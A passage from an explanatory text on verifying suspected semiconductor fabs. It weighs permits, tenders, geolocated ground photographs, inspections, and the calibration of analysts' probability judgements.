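The best next check is the one most likely to separate the remaining explanations for a reasonable amount of time and money. For a possible fab, that is usually a search for permits and official notices. For example, Gasgoo's *Another Semiconductor Project Breaks Ground in Guangzhou's Huangpu District* (September 2026) cites a post on the district government's social media account, which identifies the "semiconductor project" as a factory for packaging substrates, the bases on which companies mount finished chips. That post was enough to rule out a fab when a satellite image would have shown only a building site.

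Tenders are worth checking next. A request for bids to supply wafer-polishing machines would point strongly to a fab, while one for scrubbers or chillers would add little to what the image already shows. Tenders can also reveal the owner and the delivery dates. A secret project might publish none, so finding none is weak evidence against a fab.

Ground photographs can show signs, delivery labels and equipment hidden from above. The analyst has to establish each photograph's location and date by matching walls, windows and roof lines to dated satellite images. The vault door in the Matiran case shows that a real photograph can have a false caption. Job advertisements and interviews with builders can also help if they don't all trace back to the same source.

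An inspection is the strongest check, but it normally needs consent, so it makes sense to save it for sites where a wrong answer would matter and easier checks have failed. In the example, inspecting all 105 alarms would mean visiting about 100 sites that aren't fabs. Inspecting only the 8 or so that have all three features would find about 3 of the 5 fabs.

Analysts can estimate their error rate by recording each probability and later comparing it with what the site turned out to be. If they called 20 sites "likely" fabs, between 11 and 16 should be fabs. Twenty results leave a wide margin of error, so it is better to pool several years of judgements. Analysts should also follow up a random sample of the sites they dismissed, because otherwise they would not learn how many fabs they had missed.
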